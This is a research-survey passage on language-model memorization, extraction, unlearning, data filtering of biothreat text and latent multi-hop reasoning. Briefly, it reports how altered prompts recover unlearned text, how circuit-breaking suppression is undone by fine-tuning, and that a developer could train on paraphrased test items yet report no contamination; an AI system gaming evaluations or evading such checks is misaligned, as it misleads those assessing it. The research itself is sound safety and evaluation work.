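Under greedy decoding, a model fails the exact-completion test if it ranks 31 of 32 tokens first and the remaining one second. A slight change to the prompt or the parameters could in principle put that token first, and the sequence would then seem to reappear without further training on it.

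Huang and colleagues found something similar for text that a model had supposedly unlearned. They took 50-token passages that the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo could complete from the preceding 50 tokens, and applied published methods for removing them. After two of these methods, the original prompts still produced 22% of the passages in full. The researchers then tried about 1,000 altered prompts per passage, which began or ended at different points or replaced a word with a similar one. At least one altered prompt worked for 56% of the passages. Luck is an unlikely explanation, even with that many attempts, because the passages were 50 tokens long and the model had memorized them beforehand.

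When a model reproduces text it saw only once, luck and predictability are harder to rule out as explanations. A recovery method that changes prompts or parameters until a passage appears might produce it from a model that never trained on it, especially if the passage is a near-copy of something common. Researchers can check for this by applying the same method, with the same number of attempts, to a control model. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, estimated the structural complexity of sequences from the geometry of a model's internal representations and found that complex sequences were less likely to be memorized, particularly when the model had seen them only a few times.

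Huang and colleagues are probably right that most apparent cases of recitation after a single exposure involve text that is predictable or that appeared more often than was counted. But they measured recitation, and a model that fails to recite a text may still have learned something from it. Hayes and colleagues could identify some pages as training data even though extracting the wording would have taken hundreds of thousands of attempts. Whether such pages count as memorized depends on how difficult the text is to extract.

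### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

A count of memorized sequences mixes text a model has seen thousands of times with text it can predict from a pattern. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) proposes three categories, based on how people describe their own memories. A model recites text that has many duplicates in the corpus, as people recite a poem they have heard repeatedly. It reconstructs text that follows a predictable pattern, such as a standard form or a number sequence. It recollects the remaining memorized sequences, which appear rarely and have no obvious pattern.

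Simple rules assign sequences to these categories, and sequences that fit neither of the other two count as recollection. If a search misses the near-copies of a Bible verse, or a filter fails to recognize a template, the sequence is counted as recollected. The size of the category is therefore an upper bound on how much text the model actually memorized from few exposures.

In *Don't Forget!*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) investigated why recited text seems to need so many copies when recollected text does not. They studied Pythia models, mainly the one-billion-parameter version, and set the threshold between the two categories at five occurrences. They excluded repetitive sequences and program code, and compared the memorized sequences with non-memorized ones that had similar numbers of copies.

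At each saved checkpoint, the researchers added the sequences to a batch of real training text and calculated how the resulting update would change the loss on each sequence. They divided the update into parts, including one from the sequence's own copy and one from the other text. The contribution of one part is

$$I=-\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos(\Phi,u)$$

where $\Phi$ is the gradient of the loss on the sequence, averaged over the step, and $u$ is that part of the update, which training subtracts from the parameters. The first factor is the sequence's sensitivity to change, the second is the size of the change, and the cosine measures how well their directions agree. A positive cosine means that this part of the update lowers the loss. A negative one means that it causes forgetting.

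For a sequence's own copy, the cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited text through most of training, about 0.25 for recollected text, and about 0.18 for text that the model did not memorize. So a copy of a memorized sequence improved the model's prediction of that sequence more than a copy of an unmemorized one did. For other training text, the cosine was negative for recited sequences and became more negative as training went on, but it stayed near zero for recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues infer that other text constantly overwrites recited sequences, which must then be relearned from new copies, while recollected sequences lie in directions that other text hardly disturbs.

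Pythia's loss on the recollected sequences fell below its loss on the control sequences by step 1,000, within the first 1% of training. If five occurrences are scattered at random over the run, the chance that at least one has appeared by then is under 5%. Most of these sequences had probably not appeared yet, so the model must have been predicting them better for some other reason. They may be easier text, or have near-copies that the exact count missed. Either would also help explain why training on the rest of the corpus does not make the model worse at predicting them. Recited sequences could have appeared that early, because some have far more than five copies.

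The analysis used only 32 sequences per group and simulated the updates without the optimizer's momentum, so small differences between groups are uncertain. Even so, a simple classifier using these measurements and the current loss at step 10,000 correctly predicted whether a sequence would be memorized by the end of training for 90.6% of sequences, compared with 84.4% using the loss alone. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 88.3% and 77.3%.

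However, half of the sequences in that test were memorized, compared with fewer than 1% in Huang and colleagues' sample of the corpus. With an error rate of 9.4% for both memorized and unmemorized sequences, a scan of 100,000 sequences that included 900 memorized ones would correctly flag about 800 of them and wrongly flag about 9,300 others. Eichin and colleagues present the classifier as a check on their explanation, not as a practical tool.

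Eichin and colleagues also found that setting a very small set of influential parameters to zero stopped the billion-parameter model from completing the memorized sequences, with little effect on its loss on other text. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who argue that memorized text is spread through the model and entangled with its general abilities. But Eichin and colleagues tested the damaged models with the original prompts, and in the unlearning experiment, altered prompts still brought back much of the text that was meant to be removed.

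### Near misses and whole books

Eichin and colleagues took their memorized sequences from a list compiled by Biderman's group. When they reran the test on the same models, 10 to 20% of the sequences failed. Only a small fraction of individual tokens differed, probably because of rounding differences between computers. If two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a tiny change can change which one is more likely and make the sequence fail the test.

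Probabilistic extraction, introduced in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), avoids this problem by calculating how likely the model is to produce the correct text, even if some tokens don't rank first. The extraction probability $p_z$ of a training sequence $z$ is the product of the probabilities of its target tokens (those that follow the prompt), each given the correct text before it. These are the probabilities the model would use when sampling, commonly from only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. A single run of the model over the correct text gives all the factors, so the calculation takes about as much computation as greedy decoding. Researchers can then use $p_z$ to work out how many attempts it would take to generate the text.

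*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The open model Llama 1 13B produces the exact target with probability 0.143, or about once in seven attempts, so fifteen attempts would give a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. The greedy test still records a failure because the model gives a higher probability, 0.148, to a slightly different continuation.

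Researchers usually count a sequence as extractable if $p_z$ is at least 0.001, which means that about 2,300 attempts give a 90% chance of producing it at least once. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because a 50-token target reaches it only if the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens is at least about 87%. If that mean were 10%, the probability of the whole target would be $10^{-50}$. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that standard measures such as the greedy extraction rate understate leakage risk by up to a factor of 2.14.

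The *Gatsby* example also shows that a test for exact matches misses near-copies. Cooper and colleagues list three continuations that differ from the book slightly or not at all, with a combined probability of 0.358. A reader or a court would hardly care which one the model produced. The researchers therefore define near-verbatim risk as the total probability of all continuations within a fixed number of edits (such as replacing, inserting or deleting a token) of the target.

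There are too many such continuations to check individually. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. Random sampling is also slow. When the near-matches have a total probability of 0.01, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and reliably estimating a total probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000.

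Cooper and colleagues instead adapted beam search. Their method extends each of the 20 most probable partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. It repeats this until the last token, then adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the target. The sum can't exceed the true risk because it includes only continuations that qualify, and not all of them. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 random samples. On one passage, it found 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples.

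For OLMo 2 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, 1.42% of the Wikipedia sequences tested were extractable exactly and 2.57% nearly word for word. Some sequences had zero probability of an exact match but a probability above 0.85 of a near match. Zero probability means that at least one token of the target was not among the model's 40 most likely candidates at that point. This could happen if the model had learned the passage from another copy with, for example, a different style of quotation mark. Looser matching also accepts more text that is merely predictable, so the model may have reconstructed some of the additional sequences rather than memorized them.

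In 2025, Cooper and colleagues used probabilistic extraction on whole books, with models whose parameters are public. They could extract a few books almost entirely, but not most, although all the books were in the same collection. Knowing that a developer trained a model on that collection therefore does little to predict whether the model can reproduce a particular book.

If a test gives the model the correct text before each passage, success throughout a book doesn't guarantee that the model could recite the book from its first line. If a book has 2,000 passages and the model completes each one with 99% probability, random sampling would reproduce the whole book about twice in a billion attempts. A search for the most probable text can do much better. Carlini and colleagues used one to extend a GPT-2 sample into a complete 1,450-line program file.

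The most likely reason the books differ is that famous ones also appear outside the collection, in other editions, excerpts, study guides and quotations. The Apertus results support this explanation, since the few passages those models memorized all came from works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. A list of everything in the full corpus would include these extra copies, so it would predict what a model memorized much better than a list of the collection's titles. But an exact search would miss copies that differ slightly from the one in the collection.

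## Removing text and training again

A language model can still recite a text after a developer deletes every copy from its corpus and trains it again. In the retraining experiment in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, the smallest model still completed about 48% of the deleted sequences. The researchers also tested three larger models and several stricter filters, and the results help explain why so many completions remained.

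### Delete, retrain, test again

The researchers trained models of four sizes on the same 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document in the corpus and recorded whether greedy decoding produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 sequences, and larger models completed more than smaller ones.

Next, the researchers slid a window of 50 tokens along the corpus and deleted the window wherever it matched a sequence on the list. In the mildest version, all 50 tokens had to match. In the stricter versions, a shared run of 20, 10 or 5 consecutive tokens was enough. Such a run is an n-gram, where n is its length. Finally, they trained a new model of the same size on the remaining text and gave it the same prompts.

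| Shared run that leads to deletion | Corpus deleted (approximate) | Still completed, 304M model | 774M | 1.6B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies) | 0.05% | 47.9% | 40.1% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

For the 1.6B model, about 60,700 sequences survived the deletion of exact copies and about 1,650 survived the strictest filter.

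Deleting the exact copies removed only about 17 million tokens, or roughly two copies per sequence for the 1.6B model. The high survival rate after retraining suggests the model had often learned the sequences from other text as well.

The deletions probably don't explain all of the losses. The sequences were chosen because the first model could complete them, so a second model would probably have failed on some even with the full corpus. The 5-token filter also deleted nearly a third of the corpus, including a lot of unrelated text. That is about as much as the deletion experiment on trivia questions removed.

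### Where the surviving sequences came from

The researchers searched the corpus for near matches to six surviving sequences, two each from the exact, 20-token and 10-token filters. A 50-token window counted as a near match if fewer than 20 edits would turn it into the sequence. All six sequences had near matches, but the search was too slow to run on more sequences.

One of the six was the opening of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees a speedy trial. Near-copies in the corpus included one that replaced some of the words with an ellipsis and another that left out a comma and lowercased "state". Neither matches the deleted sequence exactly, so both stayed in the corpus. Many of the other sequences that the model still reproduced came from templates. A genealogy website, for example, prints the same questions about every surname, such as where the Irish McSweeney family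 came from and what its coat of arms looks like. After the McSweeney passage is deleted, the model can still learn the questions from pages about other families and take the name from the prompt.

After retraining, the model could still reproduce some of the removed texts by assembling them from shorter pieces. It reproduced the clause that makes the Constitution "the supreme Law of the Land" even though the 20-token filter had deleted every window that shared 20 consecutive tokens with the clause. The researchers didn't trace how the model learned it, but the likely sources are short quotations and copies with different capitals or line breaks.

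With the strictest filter, most of the surviving examples that the researchers print are predictable patterns, such as the ten times table, an alphabetical index, a calendar that counts through the days of a week, and a repeated headline. A model can continue these without having stored any particular copy.

After this filtering, the model could also still complete a list of US presidents. The prompt gave George Washington's dates in office and the first part of John Adams's. The model completed Adams's dates, then added Thomas Jefferson (1801–1809) and James Madison (1809–1817). The format is regular, but no rule produces the names or years. The model had presumably learned them from documents with different wording, in which case factual recall was enough to reproduce the list exactly.

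The researchers found no surviving text that required more than piecing together similar texts or continuing a recognizable pattern. They also used three rough measures of how predictable the surviving texts were: whether GPT-2 XL could complete them, whether a model trained on other parts of FineWeb-Edu could, and whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged them to be patterns. All three measures rose as the filters became stricter.

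A model that completes 25 tokens of a document exactly may have learned the passage from other documents, so these results weaken the common inference that the document was in its corpus. The results also affect unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget particular text. Researchers usually judge its success by comparison with a model retrained without the text, but here such models still recited at least two fifths of the removed text.

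### Why no choice of n works

The filters treat a text as present in a corpus if the two share at least one run of n tokens. Developers use similar rules to check whether test questions have leaked into their training data. OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta looked for shared runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3.

Take the sentence about Dante again, counting each word as a token and ignoring punctuation: "Dante Alighieri was born in Florence in 1265 and died in Ravenna in 1321, at the age of 56." Suppose that the corpus doesn't contain it but does contain these two sentences:

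- "Dante Alighieri was born at Florence in 1265 and passed away in Ravenna in 1321, aged 56."
- "The painter Lucia Neri was born in Florence in 1402."

Most readers would call the sentence about Dante's death at Ravenna a near-copy and the one about the painter unrelated. The near-copy shares at most four consecutive words with the original, while the painter's sentence shares five ("was born in Florence in"). Both count as copies if n is 4 or less, and neither does if n is 6 or more. If n is 5, only the unrelated sentence counts as a copy.

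Counting how many runs two texts share can help. The near-copy shares three four-word runs with the original and the painter's sentence shares two, so a threshold of three would separate them. But changing one more word in the near-copy could erase that difference.

Requiring longer matching runs of tokens doesn't avoid the problem, because unrelated pages can share long stretches of standard text. The genealogy site's passages about the McSweeney and Ragsdale families both contain "family crest and coat of arms? When did the", which is about ten tokens. Under an 8-token rule, a corpus with either passage would count as containing the other, though neither gives any information about the other family.

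In the retraining experiment, setting n as low as 5 flagged nearly a third of an ordinary web corpus as overlapping with a list of short sequences, though exact copies of those sequences made up only 0.05% of it. The model retrained without the flagged text still reproduced some of the sequences.

Someone could also exploit the definition. The researchers fine-tuned existing models on altered versions of recent texts. No altered version shared a run of text of the chosen length with its original. Many of the models still reproduced the originals, and larger models generally did so more readily. A developer could therefore train on altered test questions and still report no overlap with the test.

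### A second model and a thousand sequences

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-removal test as one of ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. The new model started from the same random weights as the original and trained on the same text in the same order, except for the 1.8% of tokens that the experiments changed. Chance differences between runs should therefore matter less here.

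They sampled 1,000 sequences that a late checkpoint of the original model could complete, again by producing the next 25 tokens when given the first 25. They replaced every training sequence that contained an exact copy with other text from the same source, and checked that the other experiments didn't put any copies back. The new model, trained on the altered data, still completed 74.4% of the 1,000 according to the main text. The supplement gives the share only as above 60%.

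The survival rate was probably higher because many of the memorized sequences were software licences and other standard wording. Replacing the training sequences that contained memorized text took 1.1 billion tokens, more than a million for each memorized sequence, so exact copies must have been very common. Text copied that often tends to have many slightly different versions too. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not try a stricter filter, which would have shown how much of the survival depended on those versions.

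In both experiments, the researchers chose sequences that a model could already complete, which favours text with many similar passages in the corpus. The survival rates therefore don't estimate the chance that a model will recite an arbitrary text missing from its corpus. That chance is presumably close to zero for a passage with unusual wording and no near-copies.

### Filtering out a whole subject

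Deleting individual sequences often fails because related text stays in the corpus. A filter for a whole subject can remove much of that related text too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter on text about biological threats. They wanted to release models whose parameters anyone could download and modify, without also releasing dangerous knowledge.

They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on another 50 billion tokens that included more scientific text and sample questions. To build the filter, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject, and kept 6,178 terms that were much more typical of these papers than of biology in general. The strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms, removing 8.4% of documents in the first phase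 and 9.4% in the second.

This filter also deleted many documents unrelated to the subject. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The researchers therefore also tried passing flagged documents to a small classifier, a model trained to tell the target papers from other text, and deleting only those the classifier also flagged. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

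The filtered models made slightly more than one pass through their smaller corpora, so they trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered model. This avoids a weakness of the trivia experiment, in which the model with the smaller corpus also trained for fewer steps.

The test questions came from WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions about biology related to such threats. The questions are meant to be harmless in themselves, so they measure dangerous knowledge only indirectly. Many can also be answered correctly without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% correct, and three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50 and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, which left 868. In a second test, with 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the model assigned to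 each answer separately, adjusted for length, so the model never saw the options together.

| Filter in the first phase | Filter in the second phase | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
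| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

All four filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one on both tests of the subject. Their general scores hardly changed, and the small declines on MMLU may be partly due to its biology and virology questions.

The two tests disagree about how much knowledge was left. Suppose that a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and picks one of the four options at random for the rest. Its score $s$ is then

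$$s=k+\frac{1-k}{4}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad k=\frac{4s-1}{3}$$

On the multiple-choice questions, this gives a $k$ of 24% for the unfiltered model and 14% for the one with the strong filter. When the options are scored separately, $k$ falls from 15% to about zero. The calculation is crude, because partial knowledge and guessing strategies also raise scores. A filtered model may still use general biology to rule out implausible options, which is easier when the options appear together. The multiple-choice score therefore probably overstates what the filtered models had learned about the subject.

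### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

A low score can also mean a model has the knowledge but doesn't use it. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to disrupt its own internal processing of text on a chosen subject. At first, the two methods lowered scores by similar amounts. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text not selected for the subject. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed low. The models treated with circuit breaking had evidently kept much of the knowledge, and the filtered ones had apparently never acquired it.

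In most tests, the filtered models also resisted direct training on the subject better than the other models did, even after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text. If they had already stored the facts and merely failed to produce them, that much relevant training should have brought the facts out quickly.

The filtered models lacked knowledge of the subject but could still use facts they were given. When the researchers put the abstract of a relevant paper into the prompt, the models answered questions about it well.

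Another experiment shows how hard it is to predict a test score from the content of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers on the subject so that the facts were wrong, then added the rewritten papers to the training data of some filtered models. They expected this to lower scores further, but it often raised them. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the field's vocabulary to guess better.

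### What broad removal can predict

Removing a whole subject had a more predictable effect than removing single sequences. One reason is that the filter took out paraphrases, near-copies and background material, so less remained from which a model could reconstruct an answer. Another is that the researchers measured averages over hundreds of questions, where chance effects of training on individual facts partly cancel out. The absence of most documents on a subject is good evidence that a model will do worse on it, but isn't enough to predict which of the 868 questions the model will get right.

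The evidence comes from one subject and one size of model. The unfiltered model was also weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the original questions, which were easy to guess, so it had little knowledge that a filter could have prevented. Larger models learn more from each exposure and might pick up more from the relevant documents that a filter misses. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say how their results would apply to more capable models.

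O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well for general tendencies as for precise scientific facts. In studies by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, models trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts depend on a small set of documents, while a model needs no specialized knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

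Even for facts, a filter can remove only the documents it identifies as relevant. A model might still infer a missing fact from several documents that each give only part of the evidence.

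## Facts that no training document states

A model can learn a fact that its training documents only imply. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about a place called City 50337, such as its distance from Sydney. No statement gave the city's real name or country. When the researchers later asked what City 50337 was, the model usually answered Paris, although the prompt contained none of the distances and the model wrote out no reasoning.

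Knowing an unknown city's distance from Sydney places it on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from another known city gives a second circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance identifies the right one. Three documents that each give one distance are therefore enough to identify the city, even though none of them is enough alone. Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts seen in training that are not in the prompt.

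### Five kinds of hidden fact

The researchers gave code numbers to five large cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The training statements gave each city's distance from 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away so that the model couldn't just pick a close neighbour. The researchers added random errors of up to 200 kilometres so that the distances would not match figures the model had memorized. Some statements gave compass directions instead. They trained ten GPT-3.5 models, each on one pass through about 5,000 statements per hidden city.

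The models named the right city 56% of the time when they answered in their own words. When they were asked to pick a common local dish from five options, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%, even though the wrong options came from nearby countries.

A model might answer "Paris" just because Paris is famous. To account for this, the researchers measured how often the model gave each answer regardless of which code the question contained. A model that always names one of the five cities, without knowing which code stands for which city, would be right 20% of the time. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the results with those of the model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models consistently beat these baselines.

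But the task was made easier by the prompts, which all began, in training and in testing, with a statement that the codes stood for real cities. The models only had to work out which ones. They also relied heavily on how famous a city was. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the training text included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city, so the researchers used only famous cities.

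They tried four other tasks as well:

| Task | One training example | Hidden fact | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | City 50337 is Paris | Names the city 56% of the time | Better |
| Coins | One flip of a coin called KLS | KLS lands heads 80% of the time | Often knows which side is likelier, but can't tell biased coins from fair ones | Very good at both, but no better on the exact bias |
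| Functions | f(19) = 6 | f divides by 3 and rounds down | Defines most of the simple functions | Not tested |
| Mixture of Functions | Three inputs with their outputs | The outputs come from either x − 1 or 3x | Poor, but above the baseline | Better |
| Parity Learning | Whether the sum of several unknown values is odd | Which values are 0 and which are 1 | Gives the right values 80% probability | Better |

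The coin task shows how much evidence a model can combine. Each training example reported one flip, and even an ideal statistician would need at least 122 flips to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% reliability. Asked which bias a coin had, all the models favored 80%, but those trained on an 80% coin favored it more strongly. The researchers could correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models by the strength of that preference. The models had therefore learned the difference, even though it barely showed in their answers. They also exaggerated the biases, predicting flips as if the 70% and 80% coins landed heads about 82% and 97% of the time.

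Results for the functions were erratic, and the researchers don't know why. GPT-3.5 correctly defined x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of having identified x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. Yet in a separate run it could define x + 883.

Mixture of Functions was the hardest test because the hidden functions had no names. In the other tasks, the model could attach its conclusion to a label such as "City 50337". Here it saw only numbers, then had to pick from a list of five exactly the two functions that generated them.

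The 80% result in Parity Learning is weaker evidence than it appears. Each example added four, five or six values drawn at random from eight, with repeats allowed. Two copies of a value always add up to an even number, so in a sum such as A + A + B + B + C, only C affects whether the total is odd or even. Such an example comes close to stating whether C is odd or even. If the draws are uniform, about 6% of the examples isolate a single value this way, or roughly 240 for each value.

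GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. On three of them, it was no better at the training task itself, so those gains didn't come from learning the examples more accurately. The researchers caution that the two models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them. They repeated Parity Learning with two sizes of the open model Llama 3. The smaller model was better at stating the hidden values, while the larger was better at using some of them in other calculations.

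### Concluded in training or worked out when asked

Two processes could lead to the answer "Paris". Training may have changed the parameters so that the model already treats City 50337 as Paris before anyone asks. Or the model may have stored many separate distances and combined them only when asked.

To find out which was more likely, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been fine-tuned on them. They asked the same questions and again allowed no written reasoning. The model did worse than the fine-tuned ones on all five tasks and essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. A model that can't find the city from distances in its prompt is unlikely to find it from distances it must first recall. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned models probably made the inference during training.

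The comparison was uneven because the fine-tuned models were trained on up to 32,000 relevant examples. But scores hardly changed between 10 and 200 examples in the prompt, and 200 flips are enough in principle to tell the two coins apart 95% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model, did better on Locations than GPT-3.5 when both had the examples in their prompts, but worse than a fine-tuned model.

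Training may favour the conclusion that City 50337 is Paris because it lowers the loss on thousands of examples at once, while memorizing a single distance lowers it on only a few. Pretraining has already taught the model roughly how far Paris is from hundreds of other cities, and the model can use those distances if it processes "City 50337" as it processes "Paris". This explanation is a guess, because the experiment did not look inside the models.

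In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new tokens to two models with seven and eight billion parameters, and trained only the list of numbers that represents each new token. This restricted where the models could store a conclusion. In one task, the training examples said that the first token was smaller than the second, the second smaller than the third, and so on. The researchers then asked about pairs that the examples had not compared, such as the first and the third.

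With the minimum number of examples, the results were inconclusive. Average accuracy over all the relations tested was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. With more varied examples, it rose to 65% for Llama 3 8B and 60% for Mistral 7B, against a baseline of 49%. But the extra examples revealed part of the answer, since some included the fact that the third token was not smaller than the first.

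The models compared two tokens more accurately when the tokens were further apart in the order. Training had apparently placed the tokens along something like a number line, on which neighbours are easier to confuse than distant tokens. If the models had instead worked through the chain link by link when asked, distant pairs should have been harder.

### Two facts from two documents

Some questions in *Connecting the Dots* also require further inference when the model answers. To name a dish from City 50337, a model has to connect the code to Paris or France, and then to French food. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by only 6% when asked to apply one hidden function to the output of another, even though its training had included such combinations of other functions.

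Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this kind of combination with invented facts. One training document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question is then "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Hay is the bridge, which links the two facts but does not appear in the question.

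They invented 693 such chains and wrote each fact in 30 different ways. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-step question with its answer, to teach the models to answer such questions. They then asked the models two-step questions about the other 243.

Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all recalled the single facts. They also did well on the new two-step questions when they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. The two open models also gave the right city no higher log probability than a random city from the test, so they had not even partly learned the combination.

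The order of a model's layers may be part of the reason, but it can't explain a complete failure. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and a later layer can't send its result back to an earlier one. If the layers that hold Hay's birthplace come before those that identify Hay as Russ's spouse, the model identifies her too late to look up her birthplace. But if facts ended up in random layers, about half the chains would be in the right order by chance. The researchers also forced the right order by training the marriages only in lower layers and the birthplaces only in higher ones, and the models still failed. Models with an extra training objective that pushed them to represent the bridge internally failed too.

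The paper first appeared as *The Two-Hop Curse*. A 2025 revision dropped that title and described several conditions under which models combine facts without writing out the steps. Llama 3 8B succeeded on some questions when both facts were in the prompt, or when both had been in the same training document. In the second case, it may not have combined the facts, because a document that mentions Russ, then Hay, then Showing also teaches the model that Showing tends to follow Russ. A mathematical analysis in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) is consistent with this explanation. In its simplified model, training on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" separately does not make C a likely continuation of A, but putting both in one training sequence might.

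Separating the facts within a document made the task harder. When facts about ten other couples came between them, accuracy fell to chance, although the log probabilities still showed a slight effect.

The better evidence that models really combine facts comes from tests in which only one fact was new. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, and then asked who created that language. The model had learned about Scala in pretraining, but no document connected its creator with Nadia. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so it would have answered about 64% of the two-step questions correctly if it had always combined the facts it recalled. It answered about 20% correctly, which is well above chance but less than a third of that.

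Tests on real facts are harder to interpret because a model can learn the answer without combining two facts. Many documents mention the song *Imagine*, John Lennon and Yoko Ono together, so a model asked "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" may have learned the link between the song and Ono directly. Balesni and colleagues removed the questions that models could answer from part of the wording. On the rest, many of the 19 models they tested, including versions of Claude and GPT, got nothing right in most categories unless they wrote out the steps.

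### Why knowing both facts is not enough

When models fail on two-step questions, they often give the answer to the first step. Asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, for example, a model might answer "Denmark". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with one to two billion parameters on 20 questions that each combined well-known facts. The models knew nearly all the individual facts but answered only 11 to 14 of the 20 questions correctly in any one wording.

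Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found the same error in larger models and identified a cause. He fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters on changed facts, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan. He then asked two-step questions that depended on those facts, such as who is the head of state of that person's country. Before fine-tuning, the models correctly answered 51 to 54% of such questions about the original facts. After fine-tuning, they recalled at least 97% of the new facts but correctly answered only about 30% of the two-step questions about them.

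Shi then replaced the numbers inside the model at the phrase "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name with those from the original model reading the word "Japan" in a neutral sentence. When he did this in one of the middle layers, a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model's accuracy on one form of the questions rose from under 30% to about 55%. So the model could still get from Japan to its head of state. Fine-tuning had taught it to output "Japan" but not to process the phrase as a reference to Japan.

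He also trained models with an extra term in the loss that pulls the internal numbers for the phrase towards those for "Japan". The Qwen model then answered 71% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 54% using its original knowledge, although the training included no two-step questions. Two models can be trained on the same new fact and both state it correctly, yet differ greatly in how well they answer two-step questions that depend on it.

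Shi's experiments changed the fact that leads to the bridge but not the fact about the bridge, so they don't explain why combination fails completely when both facts are new. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a possible reason. Its models combined facts reliably when the second step resembled the second steps in their training, and always failed when it didn't. In the failures, the lower layers had identified the bridge correctly, but the upper layers had learned only to turn the bridge's facts into answers, not to use them in a longer chain. Pretraining probably included many chains involving Scala or Japan, but the model was trained on Hay's birthplace only as the answer to a direct question.

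### Composition in pretraining

Facts learned in pretraining might be easier to combine than facts learned in fine-tuning, which is a small addition to a finished model. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. After fine-tuning on some questions, the models correctly answered at least 97% of questions about a single fact, but only about 1% of questions that combined two facts, such as when a person's friend was born. Models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all failed in the same way.

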